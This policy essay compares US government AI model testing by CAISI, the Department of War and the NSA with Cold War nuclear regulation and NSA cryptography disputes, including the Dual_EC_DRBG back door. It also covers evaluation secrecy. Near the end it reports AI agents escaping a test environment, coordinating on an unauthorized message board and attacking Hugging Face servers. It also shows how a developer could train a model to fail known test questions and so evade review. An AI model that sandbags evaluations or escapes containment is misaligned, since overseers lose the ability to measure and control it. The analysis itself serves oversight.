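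The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee, until the Washington Post reported them in May 1971. The next month the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling without waiting for its own task force to finish. Walker thinks it hurried mainly for political reasons, since it was under pressure to license plants quickly and was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. But the regulatory staff thought the rules were cautious enough to keep reactors safe while research continued.

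The rules did not end the dispute, so the AEC held public hearings. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the hearings began in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. All members of the hearing board were AEC employees. Ford and Kendall were not neutral, because they worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, the coalition's technical adviser.

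Testimony at the hearings revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the interim rules. In December 1973 the agency tightened them, in part by lowering the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The NRC describes the revisions as small but important. The hearings and the tighter rules show that the AEC cared about more than promotion, although it acted only after a newspaper had published what its researchers already knew.

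### What the 1974 split changed

The AEC had started to change under existing law, before Congress broke it up. In October 1971, its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that they should not expect the agency to fight their battles and that its role was mainly that of a "referee serving the public interest."

The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a precedent for separating AI testing from promotion, but Nixon wanted it partly to build reactors faster. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing. Critics of nuclear power also supported a split because they thought the AEC could not police an industry it was promoting. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and energy research and weapons work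 to the Energy Research and Development Administration. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), both agencies opened on January 19, 1975. The research agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

Separation gave the regulators the final say on safety, so no official like Shaw could overrule them for the sake of a breeder program. But the NRC took on much the same licensing work that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades, and it inherited many of that staff's unsolved problems.

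On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling system started, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still basically geared to nurturing a growing industry. The NRC could also label a problem "generic," meaning it affected many plants, and then license each plant without solving it.

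The accident is weaker evidence about the effects of promotion than this verdict suggests. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 had focused on the risk of a large pipe breaking, but the accident began with a small leak and a misunderstanding in the control room. A regulator with no interest in the industry's growth could have made the same mistake, for the reasons Eden gives in her account of blast and fire.

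The NRC did much more about operator training and control room design after Three Mile Island than in the four years between the split and the accident. A book review of *Safe Enough?*, a later history by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, attributes the gradual improvement in nuclear safety largely to better measurement of risk. Separation probably made these reforms easier by giving the regulators one clear purpose. We can't tell how much separation contributed by itself, because the accident, the new methods and the new agency came within a few years of each other.

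### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons to be available whenever they order their use, but never to explode by accident or without authority. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* calls this the "always-never dilemma." A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with Washington. President Dwight Eisenhower leaned toward "always" when he authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. As War on the Rocks points out, a country that wants to be certain its forces will carry out a lawful launch order may have to accept a greater risk of an unlawful launch.

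The armed services and the weapons laboratories tended to weigh the two dangers differently. The services had to deter a Soviet attack and retaliate if one came, so they would have been responsible if a weapon failed to fire in a war. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of the nonnuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, would have had to answer for an accidental explosion in peacetime. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver connects the dilemma to the longer struggle over whether civilians or officers should control the weapons.

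Coded locks on nuclear weapons are one example. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied fighter planes, guarded by a lone American sentry. Scientists from Los Alamos and Sandia proposed a device, later called a permissive action link, that would keep a weapon from arming until someone entered a code. Many officers objected that the lock might break or that the code might not arrive in time. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO. Feaver (2017) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that members of Congress had pressed for the locks, and that they may have helped prevent a disaster.

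Other parts of the arsenal got coded locks later or not at all. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) eventually installed a code on its Minuteman missiles but kept it set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy's missile submarines had no coded locks during the Cold War. The Navy had a reasonable argument for going without them, because a submarine might be unable to receive a code after an attack, several of its crew had to cooperate to launch a missile, and no ally or terrorist was likely to get aboard.

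### The slow arrival of safer warheads

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps on the way down. A Sandia engineer, Parker Jones, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

By then the Pentagon had adopted a standard requiring that new weapons have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a crash or fire. The Pentagon later listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000.

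Sandia's engineers worked out how to meet the standard in the early 1970s, according to the laboratory's documentary history *Always/Never* (2010). They put the parts that detonate the bomb behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. A switch called a strong link opens a path through the barrier only when it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a part the bomb needs to detonate. In a fire, the weak link fails before the strong link, so the bomb becomes a dud while the barrier is still working.

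The first bombs with this design entered the stockpile in 1977. Robert Peurifoy, a manager at Sandia, had been pressing since 1974 for the government to refit or retire older bombs, starting with those on aircraft kept ready to take off. The Air Force had other uses for the money, and refitting a bomb would not increase what it could destroy. In 1990, three physicists who reviewed weapon safety for Congress found that only about half the stockpile had the new design. The Navy had chosen a more sensitive explosive for its newest submarine warhead because the safer kind was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

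A preference for "always" was only one cause of the delay. Refitting thousands of weapons was also expensive, and no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia also had an interest in the safety features it recommended, since it would design them. But the Navy, which would use the missile, directly traded safety for performance when it chose the explosive.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against treating a good record as proof that a system is safe. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed the early-warning radar there. In 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. Had it hit the radar station, the loss of contact could have looked like the Soviet attack the crew was there to confirm.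 Sagan found little sign that SAC's planners had considered this. They were careful, but they were thinking about Soviet attacks and had added the bomber to make the warning system more reliable.

Feaver told the senators that the best balance between "always" and "never" depends on the strategic situation. An officer who resisted a lock during the Berlin crisis was therefore not necessarily reckless. He may have agreed with Sandia about how likely an accident was but worried more about a bomb that would not work.

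### Why agencies can disagree about the same result

A simple model, whose numbers do not come from any agency, illustrates how a disagreement of this kind could arise over AI. Suppose an agency has to decide whether to flag an AI model as dangerous. It suffers a loss F if it flags a safe model and a loss M if it passes a dangerous one. If the probability of danger is p, the agency's expected loss is (1 − p)F from flagging and pM from passing. The agency should flag the model when passing has the higher expected loss, which happens when p is greater than F/(F + M).

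Two agencies have tested a model and agree that it has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. They also agree that missing a real danger would cause a loss of 10, but the loss from a false alarm would be five times as large for the first agency as for the second.

| | F | M | Flags above | Average cost of passing | Average cost of flagging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | 5 | 10 | 33% | 2 | 4 | Pass |
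| Second agency | 1 | 10 | 9% | 2 | 0.8 | Flag |

The agencies agree on the facts, so better testing might not resolve their disagreement. A new test that moved the estimate from 20 to 25 percent would change neither decision. They would reach the same decision only if the estimate fell below 9 percent or rose above 33 percent.

A low threshold can also harm the public, because false alarms can delay useful medicines or give foreign competitors time to catch up. The best threshold would take into account the losses to everyone, and an agency's own threshold could be too high or too low. A promoter will tend to set it too high, because lost growth hurts the agency while other people suffer most of the harm. An agency that gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for growth will tend to set it too low, as Carpenter's work suggests a drug regulator might.

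An agency's interests can affect its estimate of the probability as well as the threshold it applies, but the model assumes that agencies make their estimates honestly and differ in their thresholds. The AEC's reactor developers tried to change the estimate by asking for milder assumptions. When an agency passes an AI model, outsiders often can't tell whether the agency believed the danger was small or was willing to accept a larger one.

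### Commerce and the growth of the industry

Commerce, like the AEC, has a safety office but also promotes the industry. In July 2025, President Donald Trump also put the department in charge of a program to export American AI systems. If CAISI, its testing center, wrongly flagged an American model, the department would lose sales it is supposed to encourage, so its F for American models is probably high.

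A false alarm about a Chinese model would probably do the Commerce Department little harm, because it might even help American companies. The department could therefore pass an American model and flag a Chinese one with the same test results. In 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding fits this prediction, but it also fits the possibility that the Chinese models were worse. A better test would be to give CAISI's staff results with the developers' names removed and see whether their judgments changed.

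The comparison with the AEC has limits. The AEC could refuse a reactor a license, while CAISI has no power to block a model. CAISI also depends on its reputation for finding problems. The strongest evidence that Commerce doesn't simply favor the industry it promotes is its use of export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which hurt an American company and its foreign customers. But the president's advisers seem to have driven that decision.

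### The Department of War and rapid adoption

Under NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the Department of War must make the most advanced models broadly available to its staff "without delay." An official who holds a model back for more tests is denying soldiers something the president wants them to have, which raises F. *Speed Over Caution* (*Small Wars Journal* staff, 2026) notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The article describes speed and safety under the new approach as parallel processes rather than a series of gates.

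Section 3(b) requires the department and other national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, but its head must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, connect the contract rule to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop its bans on their use in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. After that dispute, a developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for some military task has a financial reason to keep quiet. If it did, the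 Pentagon would lose a warning from the people who know the model best.

The White House memorandum can also be read as supporting caution. Its policies require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so in principle the department could drop a company that kept supplying unsafe models. But the reporting duties favor adoption. An agency head must explain in writing any decision to keep a contract with a company that has broken the policies, but the memorandum does not itself require a similar explanation for adopting a model that did badly in tests. It did order a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which was to include reporting requirements.

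The department also has strong reasons to care about some failures. A model that mistakes a friendly convoy for an enemy one could kill American soldiers, so M is high for such errors. M may be lower for harm to people outside the department, such as civilians whose data a model analyzes. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for obeying the rule, but *Small Wars Journal* found no dedicated oversight mechanism to enforce it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), an analysis by the privacy group EPIC, describes the memorandum's treatment of civil liberties as only "lip service".

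### The NSA and undisclosed software flaws

The NSA protects classified networks and breaks into foreign ones, and both jobs depend on flaws in software. If the NSA tells the software's maker about a flaw, the company can fix it for everyone, including foreign governments the agency is spying on. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, the agency can keep exploiting it, but so can anyone else who finds it.

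The government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Under the charter, it works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the software's maker reports it to the process's secretariat, which is the NSA.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether they have a stake in the decision.
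3. Those agencies discuss whether to disclose the flaw. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or law enforcement.
4. A board of agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
5. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

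Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security all have seats on the board, so the NSA can't formally decide alone. But it runs the secretariat and will often know the most about how useful a flaw is for spying. The charter also lets agencies withhold some flaws they obtained under agreements with contractors or foreign partners.

The danger of keeping software flaws secret became clear in 2017, when hackers published a stolen NSA tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the tool appeared online, but many organizations had not installed it. That May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The NSA's defenders can reply that it had gathered intelligence with the tool for years, but the public has no way to weigh that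 benefit.

AI models make this conflict harder. The government told Congress that it had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, whereas Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000, too many for a committee to debate one at a time. Treasury's new clearinghouse is supposed to help sort and fix them, but it is unclear what happens to flaws the NSA finds while testing or using a model.

The NSA's interests could make it very cautious about a model's release but much less cautious about the software that everyone already uses. Flagging a model can give the government early access to it under the voluntary framework, so a false alarm might do the NSA almost no harm and bring it a new tool. We would therefore expect it to flag too many models rather than too few. Once the NSA has the model, it may prefer to keep some of the software flaws the model finds secret.

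There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either of these things with AI, and its warning about encryption in December 2026 went against its interest in spying. Comparing how many models the NSA flags with how many other testers would flag from the same scores would give better evidence than any single warning.

### Do users know failures best?

The best argument for letting agencies test the systems they use is that they can recognize failures. An NSA analyst can tell when a model has missed a Russian break-in, but an outside tester may not know what a break-in on that network would look like. Agencies also suffer when a system they use fails, and they can test it on classified data and under realistic conditions.

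Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, makes a version of this case in his half of an article with Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Under NSPM-11, the agencies that use AI build their own tests and write the requirements into their contracts. Companies that want to sell to them then have a financial reason to meet the standard, which they might not have with a voluntary test. Nguyen does not think agencies should do all the checking themselves, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz supports the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that people will trust this administration to apply it.

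The history of nuclear weapons supports part of this argument. Bomber crews and submarine officers knew better than Sandia's engineers how confusing a real attack would be, and they were right that a lock could fail during one. But crews learned very little from flying with a bomb about what its wiring would do in a fire. Peurifoy and his colleagues learned that by burning and crushing components in a laboratory. The people they were trying to protect included farmers around Goldsboro who had no say in the design.

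Agencies that use AI are likely to have the same strengths and gaps. An agency that relies on a model every day will quickly notice if the model invents facts or stops working when the network is slow. The agency is less likely to notice if the public version helps someone grow a pathogen, because its own staff will never ask for that.

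## Secrecy and control over test results

An agency that finds a danger can often decide who else learns about it. If it classifies a test result, only people with a security clearance and an official need for the information may see it, and the agency has a large say in who needs it. These rules are meant to keep information from foreign governments, but they can also keep it from other agencies, outside scientists and most of Congress.

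Classification can shift authority between agencies without changing their mandates. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI models, so a test falls outside its mandate once the government classifies it. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into only 5 of 50 flawed programs, while the NSA reports from a classified benchmark that the same model is dangerous. If CAISI's staff can't see the benchmark, they can't tell whether the NSA's test was better than theirs or contained a mistake. They would then have little to contribute when officials decide what to do about the model.

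The sociologist Max Weber argued a century ago that bureaucracies increase their power by keeping what they know secret. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, wrote in *Secrecy* (1998) that agencies hoard secrets as assets. But most secrets also have a legitimate purpose, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of self-interest. It is more useful to look at cases where outsiders eventually learned what an agency had kept secret.

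### How far away did instruments detect Rainier?

On September 19, 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) conducted its first fully contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier, in a tunnel in Nevada. The AEC announced the test in advance so that seismic stations around the country could record it, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*. The recordings mattered because a treaty banning nuclear tests would be easier to police if distant instruments could detect an underground explosion.

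In early March 1958, while a Senate subcommittee was studying a possible test ban, the AEC said that the most distant station to record the Rainier test was about 250 miles away (some accounts say 200). I. F. Stone, who published his own weekly newsletter, remembered newspaper reports from the previous September that much more distant stations had picked it up. He went to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, the Commerce Department's office for earthquake records. Seismologists there told him that stations much farther away had recorded the test, including one in College, Alaska, at a distance of about 2,300 miles. The AEC corrected its statement within days and denied that it had meant to mislead anyone.

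The first figure, 250 miles, was too low by a factor of about nine, which made a test ban look much harder to police. A station that can detect explosions up to 250 miles away covers about 196,000 square miles, so covering the Soviet Union's 8.6 million square miles would take at least 44 stations, even with no overlap. A station with a range of 2,300 miles covers 16.6 million square miles, nearly twice the country's area. A real network would need more stations in either case, because locating an explosion and distinguishing it from an earthquake takes several.

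The AEC had reasons to want a low figure. It made the country's nuclear weapons, and in June 1957 it had started the Plowshare program to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. AEC commissioner Willard Libby gave the senators a statement about Rainier in March 1958. *The “Lost Atomic Bomb” And Its Consequences*, a newspaper article from April 1958, says in its introduction to the statement that AEC scientists were pressing for civilian underground explosions up to ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that these could become an everyday occurrence almost anywhere in the United States within two years. A ban that covered underground explosions would have threatened these plans.

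But an agency planning to hide how far away its test could be detected would hardly have invited seismologists to record it. The error could have been carelessness. The AEC's doubts about policing a ban were more reasonable than its figure for the detection range. The waves that reached Alaska were very faint, and seismologists found them because they already knew when and where the explosion had taken place. Inspectors looking for a secret Soviet test would not have that information. Further American tests in October 1958 also suggested that experts who relied on Rainier had been too optimistic about detecting small explosions.

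Detection was easier in some other cases. In December 1961, stations near Tokyo recorded a five-kiloton underground test 6,000 miles away in New Mexico, Time reported. Again, the seismologists had been well prepared. The Coast and Geodetic Survey announced the detection itself, without a journalist having to ask.

Stone could check the AEC's claim because another agency had the data and had no reason to keep it secret. Outsiders did worse with tests the government never announced. When the Energy Department disclosed 204 secret tests in December 1993, outsiders had already detected 111 of them.

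### The NSA and the standards agency

The Coast and Geodetic Survey had its own instruments and could read them without the AEC's help. The Commerce Department's standards agency, now NIST, has been weaker in its long contest with the NSA over computer security because the NSA has had most of the government's expertise in cryptography.

In September 1984, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government computers and telecommunications. The directive covered classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. In 1986, national security adviser John Poindexter defined "sensitive" broadly enough to include economic and agricultural data. Government officials also visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about their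 customers. Members of Congress protested, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's definition in 1987.

Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The act made the standards agency responsible for protecting unclassified federal computer systems. The NSA kept its authority over classified systems and was to give technical advice on unclassified ones. But in 1987 the standards agency had about 16 people working on unclassified computer security, while the NSA had roughly 300.

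In March 1989, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review proposed security techniques before the public heard of them. If the members disagreed, they could refer the matter to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and ultimately to the president. The NSA's three members could therefore delay a civilian standard before the public knew it existed. In 1994, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the agreement appeared to give the NSA more authority than Congress had intended.

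NIST had a good reason to accept the arrangement. The NSA knew unpublished methods of breaking codes, and a standard written without its help might have been easy for the Soviet Union to break. But NIST had no independent way to tell when the NSA's advice served another purpose.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

Computers need random numbers to create encryption keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods of generating these numbers. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, called P and Q. The NSA supplied these points without explaining how it had chosen them.

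The danger is easier to see in a toy version that uses powers of ordinary numbers. After each calculation, the generator divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. Let Q be 5 and P be 10.

1. The generator starts with a secret number, say 7.
2. It calculates 5<sup>7</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 17, and releases 17 as its random output.
3. It calculates 10<sup>7</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 14, and keeps 14 as its next secret number.

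Someone who sees only the 17 should not be able to work out the 14. But the person who chose P and Q may know that P is the cube of Q (5<sup>3</sup> is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10). That person can cube the output to get 17<sup>3</sup>, or 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14. This is the next secret number, and with it they can predict everything the generator will produce. With a number as small as 23, anyone could find the relationship between P and Q by trial and error. In the real generator, the numbers are so large that only the person who chose the points could know it. The real generator also discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

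Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this weakness publicly in 2007 but did not accuse the NSA of using it. Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, had asked a colleague in 2004 where Q came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way others could check and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly, but NIST still published the standard.

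In September 2013, the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator within days and later removed it from the standard. It also asked outside experts to review its cryptography work. In a 2014 report, they urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA, so that it could judge the agency's advice and reject it when necessary.

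The NSA has never admitted to planting a back door, but the evidence against it is strong. The agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that it should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the weakness. Secrecy clearly helped the NSA get its way, because the person who knew it had blocked a safer method could not say so in public. But secrecy does not fully explain the outcome. The design was public, which allowed the Microsoft researchers to find the flaw, and NIST left the generator in the standard for six years after they did.

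### The elliptic-curve seeds

After 2013, people had more reason to suspect other numbers that the NSA had supplied. A federal standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, includes several elliptic curves. A public formula turns a starting number, called a seed, into each curve. Anyone can check that a curve comes from its seed, but the NSA did not explain where it got the seeds. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried millions of seeds until it found a weak curve.

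On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had worked out where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from in under half an hour. According to the company, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock had produced them. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported that month in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he had reproduced Anthropic's result.

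Anthropic's finding makes a back door in these curves much less plausible. The NSA could have avoided two decades of suspicion by publishing a record of what it did.

In an earlier case of this kind, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s with help from the NSA, and neither would explain some of the tables of numbers in it. Critics feared a back door. Around 1990, academic researchers rediscovered a powerful way of attacking codes and found that the tables protected against it. IBM had known about the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The critics had a stronger objection to the short key, which the NSA had favored and which made the code easier to break by trying every possible key.

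The unexplained points in the random number generator probably hid a deliberate weakness and the unexplained seeds apparently did not, but the two looked much the same to an outsider.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarized. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

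CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the public had never seen most of them, and NIST's list of publications includes only a handful. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the center published pre-release tests of American models that it had carried out with its British counterpart. From 2025, it mainly published assessments of Chinese models. That September, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was China's most capable at its release but behind the leading American ones.

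Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology, so he asked the White House to allow publication only "to the extent possible." Budd also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If he was right, the director has the main say over which models the government examines and also controls who learns the results.

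The pause was narrower than the first reports suggested. CAISI was publishing model assessments again by July, but all the assessments NIST has listed since then are of Chinese models. One of them, a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out on July 23, a week after the model's release. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the most capable models did so 20 times on average.

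The selection fits the Commerce Department's interest in promoting American AI, because the reports publicly detail foreign competitors' weaknesses. More innocent explanations are also possible. CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, and developers might stop cooperating if it published their results. A report on a model that anyone can download reveals fewer secrets. The pattern was also mostly in place before the June instruction.

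The reports do more than promote American companies. They also show how well American models can hack. The Kimi assessment found that leading American models are much better at hacking than Kimi, though the testers had turned off safeguards that the public versions have. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* names two American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as better at hacking than the Chinese model. But CAISI still hasn't published a report on what any American model released in 2026 could do before its release, or on whether its developer's safeguards worked.

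CAISI also seems to have withheld some findings about Chinese models. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. In its report on DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain this and the June instruction. If CAISI had wanted only to embarrass foreign competitors, it would have kept publishing these results. It may have stopped because it had more urgent work, or because officials decided that the subject no longer mattered.

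### The framework that nobody published

Officials met the August 1 deadline to finish the June order's voluntary framework for reviewing models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. When reporters asked about the contents on August 3, a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

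According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the unpublished framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The White House had told developers that the framework would exclude open-weight models, which may partly explain who was left out. But a small company that plans to sell a closed model would also want to know how long a review might take. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

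Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had already requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued ONCD, the Treasury and two other agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names and terms of the companies taking part, and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not the benchmarks or thresholds. The group also wants records on Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE without naming any participating company.

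The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September. ONCD nevertheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No official text seems to have appeared by early December.

In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. If the framework stopped companies from sharing models with the institute, the American government would lose a check on its own results. There is no public evidence that the framework prevents such sharing.

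### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A good hacking benchmark may include software flaws that nobody has fixed, and a record of how a model exploited them would help criminals. Published questions can also end up in the training data for later models, which may then score well because they have memorized the answers.

A developer could also train a model to fail test questions. Suppose a model can break into 60 percent of flawed programs, or 30 of the 50 on a test, and the government reviews any model that breaks into at least 25. If the developer learns 12 of the programs on the test, it can train the model to fail on those. The model would otherwise have broken into about seven of them, so its score falls to about 23 and it escapes review, although it can still break into other programs as often as before. Keeping the questions secret makes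 this cheating much harder.

Secrecy can also encourage companies to cooperate. A company may be more willing to give testers an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off if it knows that competitors and foreign spies won't read the results. That was one reason the voluntary agreements with CAISI protected confidential information, and the same reasoning would apply to the NSA.

These arguments do not justify withholding the whole framework. Publishing the rules on how long a review may take or how to apply for trusted-partner status would not help anyone train a model to fail the tests. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret, according to TechRadar, but critics mostly want the other parts published. Officials may be withholding those parts to keep room to change unfinished rules or to avoid arguments about their legal authority.

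Secret criteria are dangerous because outsiders can't tell a security decision from a favor. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but rejects the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but secrecy would make it hard for even a fair administration to prove that it chose its partners fairly, much as the NSA had trouble proving the same about its seeds.

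Publication also helps researchers learn from accidents. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. The two groups found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

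Protect Democracy argues that the researchers trying to prevent another such accident can't know whether the government tests for this behavior. Publishing the framework might not tell them, because the answer could be in the classified benchmark. But officials could say in one sentence whether they test for it, and that wouldn't help anyone cheat.

### Methods, summaries and cleared reviewers

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of information, so the government could publish some kinds and protect the rest, as schools do when they publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

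CAISI already publishes guidance on testing methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on one draft guide in early 2026, and a later draft covers how to measure the extra help a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task. The agencies running the classified benchmark could publish how many attempts they allow, how long each one lasts and whether they turn off the model's safeguards. An outside expert could then spot a test that stops after ten minutes when real attackers would keep going for a day. But publishing the method would not prove that the testers had followed it.

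An agency could also publish a summary of its results. The Kimi assessment gives scores on a public benchmark and a simulated network but no instructions for carrying out an attack. Britain's AISI publishes hacking results and describes its types of test, from narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to long attacks on simulated networks. But the agency writing a summary chooses what to leave out. The AEC, for example, left the damage figures out of its 1965 letter to Congress about reactor accidents.

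Agencies could also publish the test questions after companies have fixed the flaws those questions exposed. The testers would have to keep writing new questions, which costs money, and outsiders would find mistakes in the tests only after officials had relied on the results.

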